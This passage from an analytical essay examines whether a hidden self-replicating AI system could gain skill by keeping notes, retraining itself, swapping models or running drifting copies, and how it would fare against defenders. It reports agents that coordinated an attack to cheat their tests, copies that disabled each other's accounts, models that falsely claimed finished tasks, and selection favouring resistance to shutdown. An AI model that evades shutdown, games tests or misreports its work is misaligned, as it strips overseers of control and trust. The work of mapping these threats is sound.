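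Honest work might earn a system more than theft in the long run. A reader commenting on *Personality Self-Replicators* argues that fraud and theft make up a small part of the economy compared with mutually beneficial trade, so most self-replicating agents might be ones that people are glad to deal with. That is a reasonable guess about agents that can trade openly, but a hidden system that cannot pass an identity check, or that people are trying to shut down, has much less access to honest trade and more reason to steal.

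## What if the system cannot retain what it learns?

A system that stays in operation and covers its costs may still be no more skilled after a year than on its first day. A language model's weights normally stay fixed once its developer has finished training it. Running the model reads the weights but doesn't change them, so every session starts with the same ones.

Within a session, the model can still improve in a limited way, because it sees the error message when a command fails and can avoid the same mistake an hour later. But this improvement exists only in the text that the scaffold shows the model, so the model loses it when the session ends or when the scaffold drops the oldest part of a long history.

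A system that cannot retain what it learns would have a learning rate of zero in the earlier model, so running longer would add no skill. To gain skill by running longer, the system has to save what it learns somewhere outside the session.

### How much it has to keep

A system that retains most of what it learns may still not acquire the skills it lacks. Suppose it gains 5 points of skill in every session and carries a fixed share f of its total into the next. Its level at the end of a session then approaches 5/(1 − f) points and never passes it.

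| Share kept between sessions | Level it approaches | Sessions needed to reach 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 points | Never |
| 90% | 50 points | Never |
| 96% | 125 points | 40 |
| 99% | 500 points | 23 |
| 100% | No limit | 20 |

Small losses matter this much because they apply to everything the system has stored, while each session adds only 5 points. Eventually the system forgets as much between sessions as it learns during one. If each session lasts a week and the hazard rate is 2 percent a week, a system that keeps everything has about a 67 percent chance of reaching 100 points, compared with about 45 percent for one that keeps 96 percent between sessions.

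Files don't decay this evenly, and a saved note can stay intact for years. But the system may fail to find the note when it needs it, or the website the note describes may have changed, and either has the same effect as forgetting.

### Written notes

The simplest store is a text file that the system writes in one session and reads in the next. The method goes back to two systems from 2023. In Reflexion, an agent that failed at a task wrote down what had gone wrong and read its notes before trying again. Zhu and Cai cite Reflexion as evidence that written feedback can improve later attempts without changing the weights. Voyager, a Minecraft agent, similarly saved programs for later use.

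Notes are good at storing facts and procedures, such as which version of a program works on a certain machine, which commands to run in what order, and what has already failed. They also take up little space. *Personality Self-Replicators* puts an agent's instructions and memory at 50 kilobytes, or roughly 12,000 tokens. A model with 9 billion weights takes up about 90,000 times as much, about 4.5 gigabytes, even when compressed to four bits a weight.

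A system that keeps notes has to reread them in every session, and the notes take up space it needs for the task. Once the notes are too long to read in full, the system has to choose which parts to read. To choose well, it has to recognise what kind of problem it is facing, and that may be the skill it lacks.

Notes can also be wrong. If nine in ten are correct and a job relies on ten of them, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35 percent, assuming the errors are independent. Some models tested in RepliBench took no action but claimed to have finished tasks, and a model that does this would leave its successors a false record of success. Zhu and Cai argue that checking an agent's work requires comparing the actual state of the world with the goal, because asking the same model whether it succeeded is not enough.

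An agent that succeeds once by luck and accurately records its method may pass on a procedure that usually fails. Zhu and Cai cite τ-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, in which agents that sometimes completed a task were much less likely to complete it on every attempt.

More stored experience can make an agent worse. In the earlier experiments on longer runs, some agents lost correct answers because their accumulated history interfered with their reasoning. That history was a raw record. A short, edited set of notes might do less harm, but a system operating on its own would have to decide which of its experiences were instructive.

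### The inherited-notes experiment

Zhou and Freeman's October 2026 study included a direct test of whether notes help. Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 9 billion parameters, had to install the software needed to run a language model on unfamiliar hardware. According to Tom's Hardware, the study's installation tests covered machines as different as small Nvidia Jetson boards, Apple computers and Google's AI chips.

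Successive instances of Qwen worked on the task, and each left notes for the next. The notes covered strategies that had worked and strategies that had failed, according to *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. Infobae's *Gusanos de IA que viven en electrodomésticos* (2026) reports that the first generation succeeded in 45 percent of its attempts and later generations in between 61 and 84 percent. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* attributes the 84 percent rate to the fifth generation.

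Digital Trends compares this to Lamarck's theory of evolution, in which parents pass on what they acquire during their lives. An animal's offspring inherit its genes but have to learn its skills themselves. An instance of Qwen could pass notes, prompts and code to its successor, which could then start with what its predecessors had found out. The fifth generation had the same weights as the first.

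The improvement would matter to a system trying to spread. For a model of this size on television boxes, the estimated time is 28 to 51 hours per attempt. If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, each working installation would take 62 to 113 hours on average at a 45 percent success rate, and 33 to 61 hours at 84 percent. Notes would have cut the time nearly in half, which could determine whether a group of copies replaces its members faster than it loses them.

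The strength of this evidence depends on the number of attempts. With 20 attempts per generation, a rise from 9 successes to 12 could easily be chance, but a rise from 9 to 17 probably would not be. The best of several later generations will also look good partly through luck. The fairest comparison would be with instances that made the same number of attempts without notes.

The results don't show whether the gains had levelled off. Success rates of 61 to 84 percent could reflect a jump after the first generation followed by either a steady climb or ups and downs with no trend. Digital Trends' account fits the steady climb better. Either way, there was little room for further gains on this measure, because the success rate can't exceed 100 percent. At 84 percent, the model was failing about 70 percent less often than it had originally.

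Suppose that further generations stayed at 84 percent. The notes might already have held every fact the job required, and the remaining failures might have been slips in following instructions the model had in front of it. More notes would not prevent those slips, and fixing them would probably require a better model. Alternatively, the notes might have grown so long or contradictory that they caused new mistakes, which cancelled out their benefit. Better editing could fix that. Running the experiment for another fifty generations would not help much in either case.

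Good notes on installation also did not fix the small models' larger weakness, which was putting the steps of replication together. Infobae reports that access to advice from Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model, did not help either, because the small model could not identify what to ask. A note provides information without a request, but a system has to work out what it doesn't understand before it can get help from an adviser.

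The study as a whole has had a mixed reception. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments involved no self-replication, hacking or agency, and that the set-up was engineered to succeed. The Dispute Index adds that copying a model to new hardware is different from a model improving itself. The notes experiment comes closest to self-improvement, but the model got better only at a job that the researchers had chosen and could score.

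### Libraries of code

A procedure that never varies is better saved as a program than as a note. A model following a note has to generate every command again and may get one wrong, whereas a program does the same thing each time and runs without a language model.

Storing the repeated steps as a program would save a lot of time on slow machines. If nine tenths of the work in a 28-hour installation were the same on every device, the program could do that part almost at once and leave the model under three hours of work. Tom's Hardware suggests a similar hybrid, in which ordinary code handles routine operations and an AI model runs only when something unexpected happens, so not every machine would have to run a model continuously.

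Programs are easy to store and copy, but they need maintenance. One that logs in to a website will fail when the login page changes, and the model then has to notice the failure and repair the program. Voyager could rely on its library because the rules of Minecraft stayed the same. A large library also raises the same difficulty as a long notebook, because the system must find the right program and recognise when none fits.

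The more a system relies on saved code, the more it resembles conventional malware, which gives up flexibility for speed. Saving a skill in a code library also puts it in a form that defenders can study, and security companies have decades of practice at recognising a fixed program once they have seen it.

### Specialised tools

A system can also use existing software to do things it never learned to do. A model that is poor at arithmetic can use a calculator, and one that cannot process sound can pass a recording to a speech-recognition program. Such tools can even supply some perception, which notes cannot. No written description of a spoken language would let a model without hearing understand a phone call.

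Zhu and Cai distinguish between improving an agent's choices and expanding the range of actions it can take. A new tool gives the agent more actions, but the agent still has to decide when to use the tool and whether to believe the result.

An experiment described by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes the newsletter Import AI, shows how hard that decision can be. An agent had to estimate how well a sample of material conducted and stored heat, state how uncertain its estimates were, and predict a measurement it was not allowed to make. It could use a simulator, but the researchers sometimes made the simulator physically wrong without telling the agent, for instance by leaving out heat that escaped through the sides of the sample.

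When the simulator lacked real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models recovered only at their highest reasoning setting, and older and open-weight models did not recover at all. The successful models measured where the simulator was and wasn't accurate, then took this into account.

A hidden system would most likely run on an open-weight model, so it would be in the group that failed. Notes might help a little, because "check the simulator against measurements before trusting it" is a procedure that a system can write down. But some mismatch between a simulator and reality is normal, so the system has to judge how much is too much, and a note with a fixed limit will be wrong as soon as the problem changes.

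### Learning a payment system and learning to do research

The answer depends on the skill. Suppose a system has to use an unfamiliar payment service that rejects a transfer unless ten details are right, and each rejection reveals one of them. Without notes, the system will be rejected ten times in every session. If it can keep notes, it goes through those rejections only in the first session, and after that it and all its copies can start from a ten-line list. If the service changes two of its rules, the system needs two more rejections to correct the list.

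Notes work here because the system can state each thing it has to learn in a sentence. It also finds out within minutes whether it was right, because the money either arrives or doesn't. Some obstacles remain for reasons other than memory. For example, knowing what an identity check involves doesn't help a system that has no identity documents.

Suppose the system is trying to learn to do original research. It has to choose a question worth asking, recognise whether an idea is new, and distinguish important odd results from those caused by faulty instruments. It may take months to find out whether it chose well, and even then it may be unable to tell which decision was at fault. It can record that a project failed, but to apply that lesson to the next project, it must judge whether the two are alike in the way that mattered, which is part of the skill it was trying to learn.

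Tests of AI models show a similar split between following a known method and judging a new one. CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and scored close to the maximum fifteen months later. Anthropic calls this ability a prerequisite for original research, which doesn't mean that the models can do such research.

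Judgement has improved less. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's safety report on its model Claude Mythos 5.2, which covers an exercise where teams used the model on difficult scientific problems. The report rates the model as highly capable of supporting literature review and computational analysis, but describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", as in earlier models. For example, the model overestimated how new small variations on existing work were. If such a model kept a notebook of its most promising ideas, the notebook would contain the same errors of judgement, and rereading it would not correct them.

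But "research" covers very different kinds of work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to retrain other models to be less prone to faults such as deception or flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, tried it and adjusted it based on scores on public tests. The agents' best methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents the humans' ideas to start from did not improve their results.

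The agents found these methods without any change to their own weights. A score quickly showed them whether an idea had worked, much as the payment service did. Chen and colleagues chose the problem partly for this reason, and they cite an argument that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks where flawed human judgement would let their errors pass. A system with fixed weights could therefore make progress on some research if it could measure its results. It would have far more difficulty where it had no such measure, because it might not know which of its notebook entries were right.

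No sharp boundary separates what a system can write down from what it cannot. People pass on judgement through textbooks and worked examples, and a model that reads a hundred examples may do better on the next one. But a medical student who has read every textbook still has to train on real patients, and for a language model the equivalent of that training is a change in its weights.

### Retraining the model

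Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. It can store what notes leave out, including habits, perception and a feel for which approach is likely to work. The lesson becomes part of how the model responds, so the model does not have to look anything up afterwards.

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), by the company Inherent, gives an example of how much a small model can gain from training. It describes Faraday, an agent with 27 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a single powerful computer. Inherent trained Faraday by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour leads to good results. For this training, it built 310 tasks from 100 papers on machine learning and its use in science. Each task required an agent to reproduce a figure from a paper without seeing the original, within a limited time and computing budget.

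Inherent reports that Faraday reproduced figures more faithfully than two leading commercial models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, including in scientific fields held out of its training. This is a company's claim about its own product, based on its own test. Faraday could also use coding agents as tools, so its score doesn't come from the retrained weights alone. And it learned to reproduce research, which is closer to the payment system than to original work. Even so, the result suggests that changing a small model's weights can teach it a skill well enough to compete with much larger models.

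A hidden system trying to do the same to itself would need much more than computing power for training. People at Inherent chose the papers, wrote the tasks and decided how to score them. A system working alone would have to create its own exercises and keep some back to test whether it had really improved. It would also have to keep its old weights in case the new ones were worse. Training that improves one skill can damage others, so Chen and colleagues' agents had to check that each model retained most of its general ability.

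The training runs can be short. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, each took about 30 minutes on a single H200, a data-centre processor. Renting one for that long might cost a few dollars, plus the cost of running Claude Opus 4.8 to design the experiments. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the one the agents had practised on, so a system could perhaps test ideas cheaply on a small model before using them on itself.

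Quicker methods may eventually be available. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #193* that GPT-6 Astra can "directly and usefully edit LLM weights". If smaller models gained that ability, a system could correct itself without assembling thousands of examples. For now, the agents that are good at changing other models' weights run on their developers' hardware, and a hidden system built on a small open-weight model should be much worse at it.

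Retraining could also change the system's aims. When agents set out to reduce a model's tendency to deceive, half an hour of training noticeably changed that tendency. A system that trained itself to earn more money might unintentionally change its other tendencies, and the retrained version might no longer have the original system's goals. A notebook is much safer in this respect because the system can delete a bad note.

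### Waiting for a better model

A system could also gain skill by replacing its model with a newer one. The system would not need to learn anything itself, because developers train the new model and publish it. Zhou and Freeman note that a self-replicating system could download weights from a public site instead of copying them from machine to machine. Such a system could download a different model in the same way.

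Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the best models by about four months. If the best commercial models acquired a skill today, a hidden system might have to stay in operation for only about 17 weeks to get it. At a hazard rate of 0.02 a week, it would have about a 71 percent chance of lasting that long. At 0.35 a week, the rate for a typical intrusion in Mandiant's records, the chance would be about one in 400.

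The four-month estimate is for general ability, and the delay may be much longer for a particular skill. In Clark's example of the faulty simulator, open-weight models had not yet caught up. The estimate also doesn't cover skills that no model has. If the best models still have poor judgement about what is new, the system has to wait for a developer to solve that problem and then for the solution to reach an open-weight model.

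The replacement also has to fit on the system's hardware, and according to Infobae, models that are capable enough do not yet fit in the memory available. A system on weak machines would have to wait until small models can do what large ones do now.

This way of gaining skill depends on what developers publish for download, which the system cannot influence. Infobae points out that American laboratories keep their most capable models' weights private while Chinese companies release theirs. If a handful of companies stopped releasing their best models, the delay could grow from months to years. Infobae also warns that Anthropic benefits when people regard open weights as the danger, because it sells closed models, but adds that this does not make the experiment false.

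A more fundamental difficulty is that the new model may not have the same aims as the old one. Whether it does depends on where the system's aims are stored. If they are in text files, as with the agents in *Personality Self-Replicators*, a new model can read them and continue pursuing them. But it could also refuse, since developers train many models to decline harmful requests, or interpret the same words differently.

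If the aims come from the old model's training and nobody has written them down, replacing the model removes them. The old model could describe its aims in a note, but it may not know them well enough to do so accurately. If each replacement had a 20 percent chance of losing the original aim, the aim would have about a 51 percent chance of surviving three replacements, which would take about a year at one every four months. A system that cared about its aims might refuse to upgrade and accept being less capable, or it might use the newer model only as a tool and keep the important decisions for itself. In the second case, it would need to know what to ask the newer model, which is the problem small models had with Opus 4.8.

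This is only partly reassuring for people who want to stop such a system. A more capable model running on the same machines, with the same money and passwords, could do damage whether or not it shared its predecessor's aims. It could also be harmless, or report itself to the owner of the machines.

Replacing the model also weakens the link between persistence and skill. A new open-weight model is exactly as capable on a computer set up this morning as on one where a hidden system has been running for two years. The older system adds only what it has gathered around the model, such as money, machines, stolen access and useful notes. The two years help if its goal mainly requires those things, but if the goal mainly requires a better model, the system has no advantage over anyone else who waited for the same download.

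## What if its copies drift apart?

A hidden system that replaces its model may lose its aims all at once, while one that runs as many copies can lose them gradually, and only in some copies. The copies may also come to differ in memory, skills and behaviour, and any of these can drift without the others.

Suppose two copies start with the same weights and the same notes. One finds work translating documents, and the other repairs websites. Within a week their memories differ, because each has notes on customers the other has never dealt with. After a month their skills differ too, since only one has built up a library of programs for repairing websites. The translator then loses money to a fraudulent customer and adds a rule to its notes against working for strangers, so the two copies respond differently to the same offer. Both still earn money for the same purpose. Their goals drift apart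 only if that purpose is lost or changed, for example if the second copy shortens its notes, leaves out the line about what the money is for, and keeps saving without a purpose.

### How identical copies come to differ

Different experience is the simplest cause of drift, and a tiny difference can start it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two runs of one model on the same programming task, at the setting meant to remove chance from its choices. The runs matched for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one run began planning to search for a particular piece of code, while the other began planning to look through the source code more generally. They then used different commands, and only one solved the task. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) lists three reasons copies with the same weights differ: chance, the different messages and jobs they receive, and the separate memories they build up.

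Memory can change a copy's behaviour a great deal. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) put fifty agents on a closed social network and ran the same world ten times from the same start. All fifty used one model, but each had its own written personality and kept its own memory. When the researchers gave one agent another's accumulated memories, the recipient's measured behaviour moved about 60 percent of the way toward the other agent's. Swapping the personalities had slightly less effect. However, each agent had written its memories under its own personality, so the memories probably carried some of that personality. Transferring memories between copies that started out identical might therefore have less effect.

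Copies can also drift apart through copying errors, because a copy that rewrites its notes for a successor may leave something out or get it wrong. Copies that fine-tune themselves separately end up with different weights, which makes it harder for them to exchange what they have learned. A copy can quickly send another a note, but it has no equally simple way to transfer a skill stored in its weights to a copy whose weights have changed differently.

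Selection can also change a group without changing any copy in it. If cautious copies last longer than reckless ones, the group becomes more cautious as the reckless ones disappear.

In some respects, though, copies stay alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 agents began building a game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, Anthropic asked a group of agents to make something impressive, and over half chose one of two kinds of program. Anthropic expects more variety among agents with different histories. A group can also be stable while its members change. Alisch and colleagues found that 32 of their 37 measures of the whole population stayed steady across the ten runs.

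A single token can therefore make two copies diverge, yet they may still make the same major choices. Drift helps a group of copies survive only if they come to differ in the traits that defenders look for.

### The chance that one copy survives

The 2023 sketch of an ARA threshold relied on copies differing in strategy, software and weights, so that finding one would not expose the rest.

To see how much this could help, suppose each copy has a hazard rate of 10 percent a week and has to last 36 weeks, the time the accelerating learner needed in the earlier model. A single copy's chance of lasting that long is exp(−3.6) ≈ 0.0273, or about 3 percent. If 100 copies run independently and make no new ones, the chance that at least one lasts is 1 − (1 − 0.0273)¹⁰⁰, or about 94 percent.

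Real copies would not be fully independent. They might share a bank account or a software defect, so one event could end them all. If such an event has a hazard rate of 2 percent a week, the chance of getting through 36 weeks without it is about 49 percent. The chance that any copy survives then falls from 94 to about 46 percent, and adding copies cannot raise it above 49 percent.

Finding one copy can also lead defenders to the others. Suppose there is no shared event, but each time defenders find a copy, they have a 1 percent chance of tracing the whole group. The chance that at least one copy survives is then about 35 percent, because a group of 100 gives defenders many opportunities. If finding one copy always exposed the rest, the group would last only about 17 hours on average, far less than a single copy would on its own.

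The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 shared a hazard because they all depended on one company's machines. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that many of them stopped at the same moment around the start of 12 July, for reasons METR doesn't know. By that morning, every central coordinator of the attack that METR had identified was gone, and activity dropped sharply.

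Copies with the same weights can share a hazard even when they run on separate machines. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that when something in its surroundings makes one instance of a model misbehave, other instances are likely to misbehave too. He is concerned with agents becoming harmful together, but the same reasoning applies to anything that makes a copy break down or reveal itself.

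A copy can also survive without acquiring the skills it lacks. In the example with 100 independent copies, the group accumulates about 970 weeks (nearly 19 years) of combined running time by week 36. But a survivor that never shared information with the others has only its own 36 weeks of experience, the same as a lone copy that happened to last as long. To benefit from the others' experience, it has to stay in contact with other copies, which gives defenders a way to trace one copy from another.

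### Pooling what they know

Even copies in constant contact can fail to combine their knowledge. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favored the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own that should have been decisive for the right one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups built on Claude Mythos 5 were right about 85 percent of the time, but groups built on the other models were right only 17 to 36 percent of the time, worse than chance. They tended to settle on what everybody already knew. Drift would probably make this harder, because copies that differ more have less knowledge in common.

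Agents may also stop talking to each other. In the social network that Alisch and colleagues built, nearly all the agents were in contact during the first hours, but soon most communication was between a few steady pairs. A pair that stopped talking had only about a 1.4 percent chance per hour of starting again. These agents had no task, so they had little reason to share anything. A group with a common aim might keep more of its contacts.

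On the other hand, a group gains little from copies that all think alike. *Cognitive Cells* describes this in terms of an effective size, which falls to one if every copy responds identically. A standard statistical formula with this property is N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of copies and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The combined judgement of 100 copies is about as reliable as that of two independent copies if the correlation is 0.5, and about as reliable as that of nine if it is 0.1.

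Identical copies can also interfere with each other. When Anthropic had agents share a system with limited capacity, they all constantly sent requests to try to get their jobs accepted. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Some specialisation may therefore help. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find flaws in fifteen open-source software projects. The agents built their own tools and came to specialise in different kinds of flaw. With Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21 using about a quarter as many tokens. Twelve flaws appeared in both sets. The group gained mainly by searching more widely. About half of the flaws it found lay outside the areas where the separate agents looked, and within those areas the two methods were about equally efficient.

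A hidden system would benefit from similar differences in skill among its copies as long as they kept sharing their results. It would lose that benefit if the copies lost contact or no longer had the same goals.

### How many copying errors a group can tolerate

In 1971, the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurately a self-copying molecule must reproduce for its original sequence to last. His result, the error threshold, applies to anything that passes on information with occasional mistakes.

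Suppose each copy passes 200 items of knowledge to its successor, each with a 99.5 percent chance of arriving correctly. The chance that all 200 do is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If intact and altered versions spread equally fast, the intact version becomes rarer with each generation, because it keeps producing altered versions, which almost never change back. To last, the intact version must spread more than 1/0.37, or about 2.7, times as fast as the altered versions. In general, if Q is the chance of a perfect copy and σ is how many times as fast the intact version spreads, the intact version lasts only if σQ is greater than 1.

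Intact copies can remain a minority even when the intact version clears the threshold. If it spread four times as fast as the others, it would still settle at about 16 percent of the group. If it spread only twice as fast, it could last only if it had about 138 items or fewer.

The threshold applies to perfect copies, but a system may not need to be perfect. After ten generations without any selection, only about one copy in 23,000 would have all 200 items right, but the average copy would still have 95 percent of them right. How much the errors matter depends on which items are wrong. An outdated server rental price costs the system a little money, while a missing statement of its goal could change everything it does afterwards.

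Checksums and backups largely solve this problem for files. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and almost any change to the file changes the code. A copy can compare the checksum of a file it receives with the original's and fetch the file again if they don't match. If a file is damaged later, the copy can restore it from a backup. With these precautions, weights and saved programs can pass through thousands of generations without an error.

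A checksum cannot do the same for a newly written summary, because a summary is supposed to differ from the text it replaces. The checksum can confirm that the summary hasn't changed since the copy wrote it, but not that the summary includes everything important. A backup of the full text helps only if the system detects that something is missing and checks the backup.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured how much such summaries leave out. Their agents had to rebuild existing programs from scratch under three rules against cheating, such as staying off the internet. Whenever an agent's history grew too long, the agent summarized it, and the scaffold discarded everything but the summary. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and the tenth left out about two.

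The models with the longest memories did about as well on their tasks no matter how often they had to summarise. They could reread their files, but the rules existed only in the discarded text. In records of people working with coding agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to avoid about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build. An agent can seem as capable as ever after losing the instructions that limit its work.

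These losses are far larger than the example's half a percent per item. The number of surviving rules fell from about two to one over nine further summaries, so each summary lost roughly 7 percent of the remaining rules. At that rate, a set of just 13 items would have a 37 percent chance of getting through one summary intact, the same as the 200 items in the example. The estimate is rough because it comes from two programming tasks and results varied widely between models.

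A scaffold can protect the most important instructions, such as the goal, by keeping them in an unaltered file and showing them to the model in every session. That would preserve the goal's wording, but most of what the copy had learned would still pass through summaries, and the copy might read the goal correctly without acting on it.

### Inheriting a predecessor's drift

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents keep to a goal that their instructions still state. They used a simulated trading job in which other researchers had found drift in several models in 2025. The agent had to maximise profit while messages pressed it to favour companies with low emissions. Drift was scored from 0 to 1. For an agent that had invested all its money, the score was the share of that money in stocks that served the wrong goal. Over 30 steps, every model except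 the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at zero, apart from minor fluctuations.

The researchers then had other models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. They could see the original goal and the record of what GPT-4o-mini had done. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. In a related test, several models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited.

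A copy that learns from another copy's history can therefore pick up that copy's drift along with its knowledge, even when it can see the right goal. Any method of passing on experience has this risk, including inherited notes, although a short list of facts should carry less drift than a full record of decisions.

The runs lasted only a few dozen steps and used models from 2025 or earlier, so we can't use them to estimate how often copies of a current model would change their goals over a year. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) gives figures for longer periods, such as a median of 73 interactions before drift became detectable. But those figures come from simulated workflows rather than measurements of real agents, so they depend on the simulation's assumptions.

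### Cooperation and sabotage

The attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence that separate agents can cooperate without anyone arranging it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. METR reports that about 1,200 of them found a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent took part.

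These agents divided up the work. One sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and the group developed signals such as HOLD and VETO to keep agents from interfering with each other. Some agents risked failing their own tests to gather information for the rest. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, even with a very long run. The group also had conflicts and duplicated work, and it never found the general method of cheating it was looking for during the period METR examined.

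Copies that had drifted for a year might not cooperate as well as these agents, which had been running for days at most. Many of the agents had the same kind of impossible task, so a way to cheat would have helped them all. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the 90 percent figure describes a select group. He adds that OpenAI thinks training agents to work under another agent's direction made them more willing to defer to others. Copies that retrained themselves separately might lose that tendency.

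In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which it gave copies of the same model conflicting goals. It told three copies to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and did not tell them about each other. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down each other's work.

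Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of the runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In several Mythos 5 runs, the instances held a contest between their versions of the program, and the losers gave up their original instructions.

Anthropic had given these copies conflicting instructions from the start, so they had not drifted apart. But the experiment shows that sharing the same weights is not enough to make copies cooperate. If two copies of a hidden system came to want different things, they might similarly fight over a machine or a bank account, which could draw attention to both. More capable copies might reach an agreement, although the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace.

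### Does selection favour self-preservation?

Some writers expect drift to make a group of AI systems more dangerous, because the copies that try hardest to stay in operation will outlast the others. Dan Hendrycks set out the general argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that it may become a dominant force in AI development because competition weakens safety measures. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and stresses that "selfish" means only that a system extends its influence at people's expense, whether or not it has malicious intent.

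Hendrycks was writing mainly about competition in the development and use of AI, and he acknowledged that global coordination could prevent it. The treaty advocates of 2024 applied the idea to systems that replicate on their own. They expected selection to act on goals too, and cited a simulation in which organisms evolved to play dead to avoid elimination.

The argument is sound, but selection can be slow. Suppose 1 percent of copies avoid shutdown more carefully and have a hazard rate of 5 percent a week, the rest have a rate of 10 percent, and all make new copies at the same rate. The careful copies would take about 92 weeks to become half of the group. A larger advantage would shorten this, but the group still has to last long enough for selection to work.

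For selection to build on the difference, copies must also pass it on to their successors. Many survivors may have lasted only because they started on neglected machines, and that luck doesn't make their successors any safer on other machines.

Accurate copying is another difficulty for the argument, because a system that uses checksums to protect its weights and its goal from errors also removes the variation that selection needs. It can't both reliably keep its original goal and evolve new ones. Selection could still act on its notes, tools and working habits, which vary more.

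One critic of the 2024 argument called the case from natural selection fairly weak. If escaped systems are constantly fighting off attempts to shut them down, a whole line of copies may die out before selection has improved it. Most random changes to a working system probably also make it worse, and many lineages in nature have gone extinct.

Another objection is that selection rewards what succeeds locally and soon, so it is poorly suited to producing long-term plans. Suppose half of the copies devote part of their effort to a plan that won't benefit them for two years, so their numbers grow 5 percentage points a week more slowly than the other half's. By the time the plan could help them, they would make up only about half a percent of the group.

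I find this a convincing objection to the idea that selection alone would produce a patient, coordinated group. It doesn't show that such a group is impossible, because copies of a capable model could get their ability to plan from training. They might also notice that competition was undermining their plan and agree to compete less. Self-preservation is much easier for selection to favour, because it benefits a copy every week.

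Anderson argues that groups of rogue agents will tend to become more ambitious and more persistent. Agents with ambitious goals need more resources, so they are more likely to recruit others, and groups with persistent goals are more likely to survive attempts to remove them. As an example of persistence, he notes that OpenAI once cleared the agents' original message board without noticing it, and the agents eventually set it up again. But agents of the same kind might have done that without any selection for persistence. Anderson calls the evidence from the incident mixed, because the group's goal never grew beyond cheating on its tests.

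### Which goal the new skills serve

Even if some copies survive and learn, they may no longer use their skills for the goal the system started with. In the example of 100 independent copies, there was a 94 percent chance that at least one lasted 36 weeks. If each survivor has an even chance of keeping the original goal, the chance that at least one copy survives with that goal is about 75 percent. With the shared hazard of 2 percent a week, it falls to about 36 percent.

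Where a skill is stored also matters. A program that repairs a server works equally well for any goal, so a copy that has kept the original goal can use one written by a copy whose goal has changed. A skill stored in another copy's weights is harder to separate from that copy's aims. To use it, the first copy would have to persuade or pay the second to do the work, or replace its own weights with the second's and risk changing its own goal.

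A system that exchanges information with drifted copies must also judge which ones to believe. Anthropic tested this kind of judgement by giving an agent four sources of information, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to 62 percent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 percent. A hidden system built on a weaker model might do better to ignore notes from copies it no longer knew well, but it would lose much of the benefit of having copies.

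A copy that has lost its original goal can still do harm, as can a system that has replaced its model. Drift matters more when a plan needs several skills at once and each skill belongs to a different copy. If a plan depends on three copies, and each independently has an even chance of having kept the goal, the chance that all three have kept it is one in eight.

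## Does time favour the hidden system or everyone else?

Copies that survive, learn and keep their original goal can still fall behind if everyone else improves faster. The last premise of the claim is that they will not fall behind. In the earlier calculation with improving defences, a steady learner had very little chance of success, but the rate of improvement was invented. The real rate depends on what the system is trying to outpace, and people who argue about hidden AI systems often have different things in mind.

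### Ngo's objection and the reply about a slowdown

The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied in 2024 to the treaty advocates who had called ARA a point of no return. His objection has four steps:

1. An escaped system has to work at the margins of society, because people who notice it will try to shut it down.
2. It therefore has to spend part of its effort on fending off removal.
3. To stay relevant, it also has to improve itself as fast as the leading laboratories do, with far less computing power.
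4. If it grows large enough to spend serious money, it has to fool the police and everyone else who looks into large unexplained businesses.

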